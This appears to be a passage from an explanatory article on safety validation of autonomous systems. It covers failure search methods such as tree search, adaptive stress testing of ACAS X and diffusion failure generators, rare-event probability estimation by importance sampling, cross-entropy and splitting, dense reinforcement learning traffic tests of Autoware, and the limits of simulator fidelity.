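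Guided search also isn't always faster than random testing. In the 2025 competition, each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. One requirement was that a car's engine speed stay below 4,750 rpm for ten seconds. Random testing found a violation in about eight simulations on average. ATheNA, a tool that used simulated annealing and hints from engineers who had studied the model, took about 221. When failures are this common, random sampling soon finds one, while a guided search uses up simulations on small adjustments.

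### Growing a tree of situations

An optimiser that changes the last second of a run has to simulate the whole run again. Tree search avoids this by storing the situations it has already reached and continuing from them. The best-known method is the rapidly-exploring random tree, or RRT, which roboticists invented to plan a robot's path around obstacles. In safety testing, RRT searches for a sequence of disturbances that leads the system to a failure.

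For a car and a pedestrian, the state might consist of the car's position and speed and the pedestrian's position. The tree begins with the starting state, and each round adds one more:

1. Pick a random target state, such as the car at 10 metres a second and the pedestrian in the middle of the lane.
2. Find the state in the tree that is nearest to the target.
3. Try several disturbances from there and choose the one that leads closest to the target.
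4. Simulate it and add the resulting state to the tree.

Random targets land most often in large unexplored regions, so the tree tends to spread into them. The search returns a record of every state it has reached and, if it finds a failure, the branch that leads to it.

The method depends on a sensible definition of "nearest", which is difficult when a state mixes metres, speeds and angles. It also assumes that the tree can grow towards its targets, but disturbances are often too weak for that. A gust of wind can push an aircraft off course but can't move it to any state the tester chooses. Kim, Esposito and Kumar (2005) say the main difference from path planning is that disturbances can move the system to only a small part of the state space. Many targets lie outside that part, so the algorithm keeps trying to extend the same few states at its edge.

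One partial remedy is to add a penalty to a state's distance each time it fails to produce anything new, so that the algorithm moves on to other states. Another is to draw more targets from regions that the tree has covered poorly. *Efficient Guiding Strategies for Testing of Temporal Properties of Hybrid Systems*, by Dreossi, Dang and colleagues, combines this approach with temporal-logic specifications. According to Corso and colleagues, a variant that grows the tree backwards from a collision takes more computation but was better at finding rare failures in an adaptive cruise control system.

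Search is also harder when the software under test has hidden state (memory that the tester can't see), because two situations that look identical may develop differently. The tester must also be able to restart the simulator from the middle of a run, or replay the run exactly up to that point. Ernst and Fejlek (2024) avoid part of the problem by exploring a black-box model's output space instead of its internal states.

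Cameras and other rich sensors make tree search even harder, because their readings depend on everything that has happened in the run. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) wrap the whole system under test in a larger "meta-system" and plan a path for the meta-system. A standard RRT can then build a test piece by piece, extending earlier simulations instead of restarting them. They report that this method outperformed the alternatives on an obstacle-avoiding car controlled by a neural network.

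### Choosing disturbances by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains software to make a series of decisions by rewarding good outcomes. Here, that software, called the agent, acts as an opponent to the system under test. At each time step, the agent observes the situation and picks a disturbance, the simulator moves forward one step, and the agent receives a reward. After many runs, the agent has a policy, a rule that assigns a disturbance to each situation.

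A policy can be easier to find than a complete sequence of disturbances when runs are long, because one rule covers every step. The method also handles randomness that the tester doesn't control, and many versions need only a simulator that can reset and step forward. But training can take a great many simulations, and small changes to the settings can make it fail. If the simulator doesn't expose its state, the agent can base each choice on the starting conditions and previous disturbances, using a recurrent neural network to keep a memory of them.

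### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, or AST, applies reinforcement learning to most-likely failure analysis. It treats the test as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions with four main parts. The states are the states of the simulator, including both the system under test and its surroundings. The actions are the disturbances x. The transitions are whatever the simulator does next. *Adaptive Stress Testing* defines the reward as follows:

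- While the run continues, the agent receives log p(x | s), the log-likelihood of the disturbance it chose in state s.
- If the run ends in failure, it receives a fixed reward R, which is zero or more.
- If the run ends without failure, it receives −d, where d is the miss distance.

The agent maximises the total. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, and R is the same for every failure, so the failing run with the highest total is the most likely failure. Without the miss distance, the agent could not distinguish a near miss from a run in which the two aircraft never came close.

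R must be large enough that failures score higher than runs without one. In the earlier example of four sensor errors, using relative log-likelihoods instead of the full ones, the more likely failure scores −8 when R is zero. A run with no errors, in which the car misses the pedestrian by three metres, scores −3, so the agent would choose the miss. Setting R to 1,000 fixes this, because the two failures then score 992 and 982 while the miss still scores −3.

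This form of AST requires the agent to observe the state. The testers of ACAS X could not provide this because their prototype was a compiled program that did not expose its memory. Instead, they had the agent choose only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, one for each time step. A seed fixes the random draws, so replaying the same seeds always reproduces the same situation. The list of seeds can therefore stand in for the hidden state.

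The testers searched these lists with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm better known for playing board games. In each iteration, the algorithm simulates one encounter. It follows seeds that have led to high rewards, with a bonus for those it has tried less often, until it reaches the edge of the tree. It adds a new point there, completes the encounter with random seeds, and uses the total reward to update every point along the way. There are too many seeds to try them all, so the algorithm limits how many it considers at each point. With the study's settings, it chooses from about 25 seeds at a point it has visited 100 times.

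The disadvantage of seeds is that neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the algorithm can't improve a failure by making a turn slightly tighter. It can only keep the early part of a promising encounter and try other endings.

### What the search found in ACAS X

The study took 100 encounters between two aircraft from the radar-based model and ran a separate search of 2,000 iterations on each. Both aircraft carried ACAS X. The sensors had no noise, and pilots followed every instruction exactly, with a delay of five seconds for the first and three seconds for later ones. The disturbances were the manoeuvres pilots made when they were not following an instruction.

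The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. In one, an aircraft received an instruction to climb but dropped below the other aircraft before its pilot responded, so it began its climb from underneath. ACAS X later reversed the instruction, but the pilot's delay left too little time. Other failures involved unusually fast turns, pilots who first moved the opposite way from the instruction, and aircraft that suddenly climbed or dived toward each other as they were about to pass. ACAS X could guard against such sudden moves by intervening earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts.

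The search also found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters among three aircraft, this time with 1,000 iterations each. Some of these encounters revealed a different problem, in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages and followed the same vertical rate as they closed on one another. Aircraft agree in pairs on which will climb and which will descend, so messages can conflict when there are three. Normally only one aircraft receives conflicting messages, and it stays level while the others go around it. The ACAS X developers already knew about this problem, and they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

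The study chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and then searched for the worst that could happen, so these percentages are not failure rates. When researchers simulated nearly six million encounters without any search, a later prototype had a near collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000, compared with 2.2 for TCAS.

The researchers also compared the tree search with random simulation, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. Random simulation found no near collisions in any of the 100 encounters, while the tree search found more as its computing time increased.

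A further experiment looked for encounters that one system handles and the other doesn't. The agent ran two simulators with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and received a reward when ACAS X failed and TCAS stayed safe. From 2,700 starting positions, it found 28 near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, spread across ten starting positions. With the roles reversed, it found 39 that occurred only with TCAS, spread across 22. The number of starting positions is the better measure, because the algorithm kept the ten best results for each one and these may be near copies.

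Some of the ACAS X failures happened because the system waits longer than TCAS before alerting. This avoids many unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. Developers can use the same method to compare new software with the previous version. This can reveal failures that an update introduced, even if the update makes the system safer overall.

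AST tends to return variations on one failure. After it finds a near collision, its reward favours only more likely versions of that event. An engineer may fix that problem and never learn about a slightly less likely failure with a different cause.

### Learning to generate many failures

Delecki and colleagues train a diffusion model to find several kinds of failure at once. Training adds increasing amounts of random noise to disturbance sequences, and the model learns to remove it. The model can then turn pure noise into new sequences. The aim is to produce failing sequences in proportion to their likelihood, p(x).

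Failures are too rare to provide the training data at the start, so the method approaches them in stages:

1. Simulate 10,000 sequences from the disturbance model and record the robustness of each.
2. Set a threshold that the worst half of the runs fall below.
3. Train the diffusion model on the runs below the threshold, along with their robustness values.
4. Ask the model for new sequences with robustness between the threshold and failure, simulate them, and add them to the data.
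5. Lower the threshold and repeat until it reaches failure.

Delecki and colleagues tested their method on five problems, ranging from a toy example with two variables to the system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, which has 1,200 variables. The toy example has two separate, mirror-image failure regions. A single answer is not enough there, because a search for the most likely failure will return a point in only one region. The lunar lander problem has 400 variables, and the method was limited to 100,000 simulations. The same number of random landings would produce an average of 0.06 failures. Delecki and colleagues report that their method produced more varied failures than AST, in proportions closer to the true ones. It also did better than the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple probability distribution to the worst runs.

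*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compares two kinds of failure generator, a diffusion model and the cross-entropy method, at a road junction where a second car can approach from different directions. The study drew more than 1,000 failures per scenario from the diffusion model and compared them with failures from random simulation. The diffusion model reproduced the overall pattern of the simulated failures, even in a scenario where they were widely scattered. The cross-entropy method did worse, producing too many failures of a rare type and too few of two common types when the other car came from the north, and missing two common groups when it came from the west.

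Diffusion models can miss failures too. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) applies the same approach to help a car plan its route through a junction. Failures were much more frequent when the other car came from the north, so they soon dominated the training data, and the model missed failures from other directions. The researchers had to train a separate model for each direction. This worked because they knew the directions in advance, but an engineer who doesn't know what kinds of failure exist can't train a separate model for each kind.

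A generator's results are also hard to check when failures are rare. These studies compare its failures with those from random simulation, which must find enough failures for the comparison. For the lunar lander, this already took 520 days of computing. For a system that fails once in a billion runs, an engineer would have to trust the generator without such a comparison. Errors can also build up during training, because after the first stage the model generates the new examples itself, and the published algorithm doesn't reweight them to match p(x).

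### When a search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, the ACAS X search found no near collision. The researchers say they can't tell whether none was possible from those starting positions or the algorithm missed one.

The 2025 competition shows how badly a search can miss. One requirement was that a simulated car's speed stay below 120 for 20 seconds. Random testing found no violation in ten attempts of 1,500 simulations each. ARIsTEO and ATheNA, two guided tools, found none either. Another tool, FReaK, found a violation in all ten attempts, after about five simulations on average. It fits a simplified mathematical model to the first few runs, calculates which input would bring that model closest to failure, and tries it on the real simulator. (The tools could choose how to represent the inputs, which may account for part of the difference.)

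The 15,000 random runs show with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 5,000 inputs of the kind sampled would break the requirement. This is the same calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for road miles. A guided search that finds no failures can't provide such a figure, even if it runs longer than the random test, because it doesn't draw its inputs at random.

Some methods try to measure how much of the space a search has covered. Dispersion, for example, is the radius of the largest ball that fits in the space without containing a tested point. With 600 variables, any practical number of tests leaves almost all of the space empty. Corso and colleagues describe a rule that stops a tree search when new points no longer increase the coverage, which may mean that the tree has reached every state it can or that it has got stuck. Part-X, an algorithm in the competition, divides the space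 into regions and gives a probability that failures remain, assuming that robustness changes smoothly within each region.

A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence of safety if the same method, with the same budget, finds failures that are known to exist. Engineers can check this by running the method on an older version of the software with known failures, or on a version with a deliberate fault. Even then, the result applies only to the disturbances included in the model. The ACAS X simulations had noiseless sensors, so the search could not have found a near collision caused by a random sensor error.

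## How is the probability of a rare failure estimated?

A search can show that a car is able to crash, but its developer also needs to know how often it will. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether the car drove correctly depends on whom it endangered and how people weigh that. The paper therefore estimates the probability that a safety measure, such as the time to collision, falls below a threshold in ordinary traffic, rather than trying to prove the car correct.

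### Counting failures in random runs

The simplest way to estimate a failure probability P is to draw n disturbance sequences from the disturbance model, simulate them all, and divide the number of failures by n. Each run counts as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so a single run has variance P(1 − P) and the average of n runs has variance P(1 − P)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by P gives the relative standard error:

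√((1 − P) / (Pn))

When P is small, the relative error of the estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or about 100 million runs if the system fails once in a million. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule as 10ʳ⁺² runs for a probability of 10⁻ʳ.

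The two billion random landings of the simulated lunar lander produced about 1,100 failures, so the estimated failure probability has an error of about 3%. Stopping once the error fell to 10% would have saved most of the computing time but still taken about 47 days.

Plain sampling has two advantages that faster methods partly give up. A system with 400 random variables needs no more runs than a system with four, because the number of variables doesn't appear in the formula. Each kind of failure also occurs, on average, as often as the disturbance model predicts. But if no run ends in failure, the estimate and its apparent error are both zero, which is obviously wrong. The tester can then give only an upper limit on the failure probability, calculated in the same way as for road miles driven without a death.

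### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the disturbances from a different distribution, called the proposal q(x), that produces failures more often. The tester then corrects the estimate for having used the proposal.

Let I(x) be 1 if the sequence x makes the system fail and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is the total probability of all the failing sequences. (For continuous disturbances, the sum becomes an integral.) Multiplying and dividing by q(x) doesn't change it:

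P = Σ p(x) I(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × I(x)

The right-hand side is the average value of [p(x) / q(x)] × I(x) when x comes from q. So the tester draws n sequences from q, simulates them, and calculates:

estimate of P = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The weight w is the likelihood ratio. If the proposal q makes a failure 1,000 times as common as it really is, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as q gives some probability to every failure that can really happen.

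Suppose that a car crashes when a single sensor error, drawn from a standard normal distribution, exceeds 4.75 standard deviations. That happens about once in a million runs. If the proposal is the same bell curve centred at 4.75, half of the runs end in a crash, and a run with an error of exactly 4.75 counts as about one 80,000th of a failure. The variance of the weighted results gives a relative error of about √(5.4/n) after n runs, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 540 runs, compared with about 100 million when sampling from the original distribution.

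The ideal proposal is the distribution of failures, q(x) = p(x) I(x) / P. Every run would then fail and have a weight of P, so a single run would give the answer. Writing this proposal down requires knowing P, so it serves only as a target. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method to the outputs of language models, describes a good proposal as one that makes every failure more likely by a similar factor, so that the weights stay stable.

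Importance sampling is difficult for long runs. If the disturbances are independent from step to step, the weight of a run is the product of one likelihood ratio per time step. With 100 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at each step gives a weight of about 14,000, while a ratio of 0.9 gives about 0.00003. A proposal distribution that is slightly wrong at every step can therefore make the estimate depend almost entirely on a few runs.

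### A precise estimate that is wrong

Suppose that the same car also crashes when the sensor error is below −4.75. The true failure probability is then two in a million, but the tester knows only about the crashes caused by positive errors and keeps the proposal centred on 4.75. That proposal produces an error below −4.75 only about once in 10²¹ runs.

After 540 runs, the tester gets an estimate of about one in a million with an apparent error of 10%. After 54,000 runs, the apparent error falls to 1%, but the estimate is still half the true value. The method is still mathematically unbiased. Any large negative error would have a weight of more than 500 trillion, and these weights would bring the average over endless repetitions up to two in a million, but a tester who does only one set of runs will not see any of them.

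*Iterative Unalignment* calls this problem under-coverage. It is hard to spot from the results because the few enormous weights that would warn of it appear only if the proposal happens to produce a run from the neglected region.

One precaution is to draw some of the runs, say a tenth, from the original disturbance model. No weight can then exceed ten, so one freak run cannot dominate the estimate. But this precaution does little to reveal the missing failures. In the example, a crash from a negative error would turn up about once in ten million runs.

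*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of runs: the estimate is within a stated distance of the true value, with a stated confidence. Such guarantees generally depend on a limit on the size or variability of the importance weights, and a proposal distribution that rarely samples one kind of failure breaks that limit.

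### Learning the proposal by cross-entropy

In the one-sensor example, anyone can see where the proposal should go. For a car with hundreds of disturbances, the computer has to learn it. The cross-entropy method starts with a family of distributions, such as all bell curves, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal to the candidate, and minimising that is the same as choosing the candidate q that maximises:

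Σ p(x) I(x) log q(x)

For bell curves, the answer is simple. The best centre and spread are the weighted average and weighted spread of the failing runs. But at the start there are no failing runs to average, so the method works towards failure in stages:

1. Draw 1,000 runs from the current proposal, which at first is the disturbance model.
2. Find the tenth of the runs that came closest to failing. If more than a tenth failed, take all the failures instead.
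3. Fit a new proposal to those runs, weighting each by p(x)/q(x).
4. Repeat until the runs in step 2 are all failures, then use the fitted proposal for the final estimate.

If failures occur only above 4.75, the spread is fixed, and there is no sampling noise, the centre of the proposal moves from 0 to 1.75, then to 3.32, 4.80 and 4.95. Learning the proposal takes about 4,000 runs.

If there is a second failure region on the negative side, the runs closest to failure lie on both sides, and a single bell curve can cover both only by becoming very wide, which wastes most of its runs in the middle. If one side has slightly more of those runs by chance, the curve can instead shift towards it, and the next round contains even fewer from the other side. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when failures fall into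 several separate groups. Mixing several bell curves helps if the early rounds contain examples of every group.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't need a proposal. It breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Nearly every crash is first a near miss, and before that a moment when two vehicles are closer than usual. If every failing run must pass through levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to Lₖ, where the last level is failure itself, then:

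P = P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × … × P(Lₖ given Lₖ₋₁)

Suppose there are six levels, and a run has a 0.1 chance of reaching the first and, from each level, a 0.1 chance of reaching the next. The chance of reaching the sixth is then one in a million. The tester simulates 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first level. From each of those 100, the tester starts ten new runs, which share its history up to that level and then receive new random disturbances. About 100 of the new runs reach the second level, and so on.

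By the plain-sampling formula, estimating a probability of 0.1 from 1,000 runs gives a relative error of √(0.9 / 100), or about 9.5%. If the six estimates are independent, their relative variances add, so the relative error of their product is about √(6 × 0.009), or 23%. This takes 6,000 runs in all, while plain sampling would need about 18 million for the same accuracy.

The 1,000 runs at each level come from only about 100 ancestors, so the estimates aren't independent and the true error is usually larger than 23%. Like tree search, the method requires a simulator that can restart from the middle of a run. Subset simulation, a closely related method, instead makes small random changes to whole disturbance sequences and keeps those that still reach the level. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines such nested levels with importance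 sampling to handle several kinds of failure at once.

Splitting can also miss a kind of failure, for the same reason that near misses are a poor guide to deaths on the road. Suppose a car usually crashes because it brakes too late, but sometimes because it doesn't recognise a cyclist. Most of the runs that pass the early levels will involve late braking. Runs in which the car doesn't recognise the cyclist look normal until the last second, so they and their copies may all be discarded before the final level. The estimate then covers only late braking, and the results don't reveal the omission.

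### Bayesian safety validation

Cross-entropy and splitting both require a measure of how close a run came to failing, but some systems report only success or failure, such as a neural network that looks for a runway in camera images during landing. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested such a network with images from the flight simulator X-Plane. They varied the aircraft's approach angle, which was usually close to three degrees, and its distance from the runway, up to four nautical miles. The network failed if it didn't detect the runway.

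Their method is a form of Bayesian optimisation that uses a statistical model called a Gaussian process. For any angle and distance that nobody has tried, the model predicts the chance of failure and gives an uncertainty for that prediction. Each round adds three new tests:

- One where the model is most uncertain, which looks for failures in unexplored conditions.
- One on the predicted boundary between success and failure, which makes the boundary more exact.
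- One at random from the predicted failure region, with likely conditions coming up more often.

When choosing uncertain and boundary points, the search at first favours conditions that are likely in real use. This preference fades, so the search eventually covers unlikely conditions too.

When the tests are finished, the network is no longer needed. The computer goes through a grid of 500 by 500 combinations of angle and distance, and adds up the probability of those where the model predicts a failure:

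estimate of P = Σ p(x) g(x) / Σ p(x)

Here g(x) is 1 where the model predicts failure and 0 elsewhere. The 250,000 evaluations take little compute because they require no images and no runs of the network.

After 999 tests, Moss and colleagues had seen the network miss the runway 571 times, and they estimated the failure probability at 0.0058. The estimate had settled after just over 400 tests. In 999 random tests, they would have expected about six failures, and the estimate would have had an error of about 40%.

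Nobody knows the true failure probability of this network, so the accuracy of the estimate is unknown. Moss and colleagues instead measured accuracy on three invented two-variable problems with known answers. After 999 tests, the average error was between 0.1% and 0.7%. On one problem, plain sampling found no failures in 252,500 runs.

They also tried the method with some of its three parts missing, on a problem with two separate failure regions and a limit of 90 tests. With all three parts, the error was 3.6%. With boundary tests alone, it was 94%, because the method kept refining the edge of a region it had already found and explored too little.

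These results show that carefully chosen tests can replace a very large number of random ones when there are two variables, but they are much weaker evidence about driving. A failure probability of 0.0058 isn't very rare, and plain sampling would estimate it to within 10% in about 17,000 runs. A grid of 500 points per variable is also impossible with 600 variables, and Moss and colleagues warn that this way of calculating the total may not scale. The estimate also depends on the model's predictions, so a small failure region that no test has hit counts as safe. Despite these limits, the method was already supplementing the US certification of machine-learning components for an autonomous cargo aircraft in 2023. The aviation company Xwing funded the work.

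### Proposals that depend on the situation

In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) address systems that act over many time steps. They train a neural network to propose disturbances for each state, rather than learning a distribution over whole disturbance sequences. For example, the network might give a higher probability to a step towards the road when a pedestrian is still on the kerb, and to the pedestrian slowing down when they are already in front of the car. The weight of a run is the product, over all its time steps, of each disturbance's probability under the disturbance model divided by its probability under the network.

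To train the network, the method keeps a set of stored runs and repeats these steps:

1. Simulate new runs with the network choosing the disturbances.
2. Compare each new run with a stored one. Calculate a score for each, equal to its probability under the disturbance model, times a measure of how close it came to failing, divided by its probability under the network.
3. Replace the stored run if the new one scores higher. If it scores lower, replace it anyway with a probability equal to the ratio of the two scores.
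4. Train the network to imitate the disturbances in the stored runs.

Over many rounds, the stored runs come to resemble real failures in roughly the right proportions. The second step measures closeness to failure on a steep curve that gives near misses a little credit, so the training has some guidance before it finds a failure.

Delecki and colleagues tried this on four simulated systems. The simplest was a pendulum that a controller must keep upright while random forces push it for 20 time steps. The others were a car at a pedestrian crossing, a system that steers aircraft away from each other, and the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system. They took the true failure probabilities from ten million random runs of each system, then gave every method ten attempts of 50,000 runs each. The table gives each method's average size of error as a share of the true probability.

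| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | Earlier reinforcement learning method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 5.9 | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision | 6.6 | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The cross-entropy method gave precise but wrong estimates for the pendulum. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the method learned to push it only one way. Its estimates were 54% too low on average and varied by only about five percentage points between attempts. Plain sampling varied far more, by 99% (the formula predicts 101% with about one failure expected in 50,000 runs), but its errors went in both directions. The reinforcement learning method did even worse on the collision-avoidance system,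 with estimates 91% too low and a spread of ten percentage points. A tester who trusted those estimates because they agreed would have put the risk at about a tenth of its true value.

The new method avoided this on the pendulum because the best disturbance depends on which way the pendulum is leaning. On the F-16, it learned to add an error to the measured roll angle just before the aircraft started to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre. But the network still produces a single bell curve in each state. If a car could crash after swerving to either side from the same position, one bell curve would cover both poorly. Delecki and colleagues plan to try more flexible distributions. The network also needs the state as an input, which the testers of the ACAS X prototype could not observe.

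The gain in speed was moderate. On the F-16, the new estimates varied by about 10%, and plain sampling would need about 1.5 million runs to match that, 30 times as many as the new method. On aircraft collision avoidance, plain sampling would need about 12 times as many. The smallest errors in the table are close to the limit of what this experiment can measure. Ten million random runs of the pendulum contain only about 196 failures, so the "true" probability is uncertain by about 7%.

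### Dangerous drivers in virtual traffic

A car on a city street meets many other road users over a whole journey, so a proposal distribution has many more variables to control. Liu and Feng (2022) wrote in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that most tests based on importance sampling could handle only short stretches of driving with a few other vehicles, because the variance can grow exponentially with the number of variables. In 2023, they and their colleagues published a method for addressing this, which they call dense reinforcement learning, in *Nature*.

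The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes an experiment in which a real automated car drove among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, an urban one in Ann Arbor and a highway one in Ypsilanti. The researchers had trained the virtual vehicles to perform dangerous manoeuvres that are rare in real traffic.

If the proposal changes another driver's natural behaviour only at the few moments when a dangerous manoeuvre could cause a crash, it matches the disturbance model at every other time step. The ratio between the two is one at those steps, so the weight for a long journey is the product of only a few ratios.

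The same idea makes the training easier. Reinforcement learning adjusts a network according to an average over many samples, and in ordinary traffic, nearly all of those samples contain no useful information about crashes. Let X be what one sample contributes, and let ρ be the fraction of samples that come from critical moments. Liu and Feng assume that the ordinary samples contribute zero on average. Dropping them leaves the average μ unchanged. If X² is also independent of whether a moment is critical, the variances with and without the ordinary samples are:

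with: E[X²] − μ²
without: ρE[X²] − μ²

The variance from training on all samples is at least 1/ρ times the variance from training on only the critical ones, where ρ is the fraction of samples that are critical. If one sample in a million is critical, dropping the others cuts the variance by a factor of at least a million. The method is called "dense" because the network learns only from the samples that carry information.

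Choosing those samples is the hard part. Liu and Feng point out that the network has to learn from near misses as well as crashes. Even a run that ends in a crash may begin with ordinary driving. If a failure begins at a moment that the method treats as ordinary, the virtual drivers won't make that failure any more common in the test than it is on the road.

The University of Michigan's article gives the saving over testing in unaltered traffic as a factor of 1,000 in its headline, but as 99.99% of test miles in its text, which would be a factor of 10,000. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, puts it at between 1,000 and 100,000. The saving depends on the car as well as the method, because plain sampling takes longer the safer the car is. Human drivers in Michigan crash about three times per million miles. Measuring a rate that low to within 10% would take about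 33 million miles of plain simulation, or between 330 and 33,000 miles with a saving of 1,000 to 100,000 times.

The group has since built the method into TeraSim, a free traffic simulator, and used it to test Autoware, an open-source driving system. Sun and colleagues tested Autoware's planning software, which they gave perfect information about its surroundings. From about 6,000 test drives, which took 936 hours, they estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles. In one crash, Autoware braked to a stop when another vehicle cut in, then pulled away so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it. A test that ended after the cut-in would have counted the drive as a success.

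Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, estimated that Autoware has 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, based on about 3,500 laps of a simulated urban test track. That is about 1,000 times the human rate they used, 3.00 crashes per million miles. Sun and colleagues had arrived at about 2,000 times the human rate, using 1.86 crashes per million miles for humans, so much of the difference between the two results comes from the benchmark.

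In both studies, the crash rate was so high that plain simulation could have measured it. At three crashes per 1,000 miles, a simulated car would crash about 100 times in 33,000 miles. The studies show that the method works on a complete driving system over whole journeys, but they don't test it on a car nearly as safe as a human driver, the case in which developers need it most.

Liu and colleagues also checked the simulated traffic. With only human drivers, the simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00. Sun and colleagues explain that the simulator can adjust how often drivers misbehave until its crash rate matches the real one, so the match is less reassuring than it looks.

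### A commercial truck

Commercial software is harder to make fail. For *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) worked with engineers at Torc Robotics, which develops driverless trucks. In their simulations, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A simple driving model common in academic studies crashed in 40% of random runs. The commercial software didn't crash in any of its 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours in total. By the calculation for crash-free runs, its crash probability under those errors is below about one in 670, with 95% confidence.

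Adaptive stress testing and the diffusion method from the previous section were each given 1,000 training runs. In a further 300 runs, adaptive stress testing produced a crash 94.6% of the time and the diffusion method 3.1% of the time. Like the ACAS X results, these percentages are not failure rates. To get a failure rate, a tester would have to weight each crash by its likelihood ratio.

Adaptive stress testing would probably give too low a weighted total, because its crashes again tended to follow a single pattern. The diffusion method's crashes were more varied and more likely, but it produced only nine in the 300 runs. Even if all nine had the same weight, the estimate would have an error of about a third.

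## When is the evidence enough to deploy?

Torc's 2,000 simulated runs without a crash put an upper limit on how often the software crashes the truck in the simulator. That limit applies on a real motorway only if the simulator is realistic enough, which more simulated runs can't show. A developer who wants to release a vehicle therefore has to defend the simulator as well as the result. In some countries a government authority then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before the vehicle goes on sale, and in others the developer decides.

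### How a simulated result can mislead

Suppose a car crashes only when a single sensor error exceeds five standard deviations, and these errors follow a bell curve in the disturbance model. The estimated chance of a crash is then about one in 3.5 million runs. If the real sensor's standard deviation is 20% larger than the model's, the same error is only 5/1.2 = 4.17 real standard deviations from zero, so the true chance of a crash is about one in 65,000, or about 50 times the estimate.

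Comparing the simulator with reality on common events would barely reveal the mistake. The extra noise makes an error of two modelled standard deviations about twice as common, so a simulator that underestimates the rate of near misses by a factor of two may underestimate the rate of crashes by a factor of 50. A few hundred readings from the real sensor would reveal the 20% difference in spread, but not a mistake in the modelled shape of the curve at five standard deviations.

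Simulators also go wrong when they treat errors as independent. Suppose a camera takes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten. If the simulator draws each miss separately, the chance that the camera misses the pedestrian in any given run of 20 frames is 1 in 10²⁰. On the road, the low sun that hid the pedestrian in one frame is still there in the next, so missing the pedestrian for two seconds may be quite common. Scattered misses do little harm, but a two-second gap can kill someone, and the camera's average miss rate is the same in both cases. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) argue in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report on a seminar of engineers and researchers, that safety is a property of the whole system and that a "safety metric" for a machine-learning component is a contradiction.

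Some simulators leave out the sensors and give the planning software a perfect list of nearby objects, as Sun and colleagues did with Autoware. This is fast, but it can't reveal crashes caused by the car failing to see something. Other simulators can reveal those crashes because they generate artificial camera images or laser scans. However, a neural network may react to details of an artificial image that a person wouldn't notice, and so perform better or worse than it would on the road.

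The simulated road users matter as much as the sensors. The rear-end crash that followed Autoware's slow start would not have appeared if every simulated driver had kept a safe distance and braked in time. If simulated drivers are too aggressive, however, engineers who tune a car against them may produce one that waits at junctions far longer than necessary.

A vehicle may also meet hazards that nobody specified, such as a fire hose lying across the road. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend that developers start with the whole transport service, including roadside sensors and cloud systems, and work down to the car. For example, a robotaxi fleet may need a mobile network to reach its remote staff. If the network fails, a hundred cars may stop at once, and some may block an ambulance. Developers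 who analyse only one car might miss this and treat a lost connection as a harmless stop.

### Checking a simulator against recorded driving

Engineers can rebuild a recorded drive in the simulator, run the same software in it, and compare the simulated drive with the real one. If the real car began braking 30 metres from a cyclist and the simulated car begins at 22, something in the simulator is wrong. They can also give the perception software a real image and an artificial image of the same scene and check whether it detects the same objects in both.

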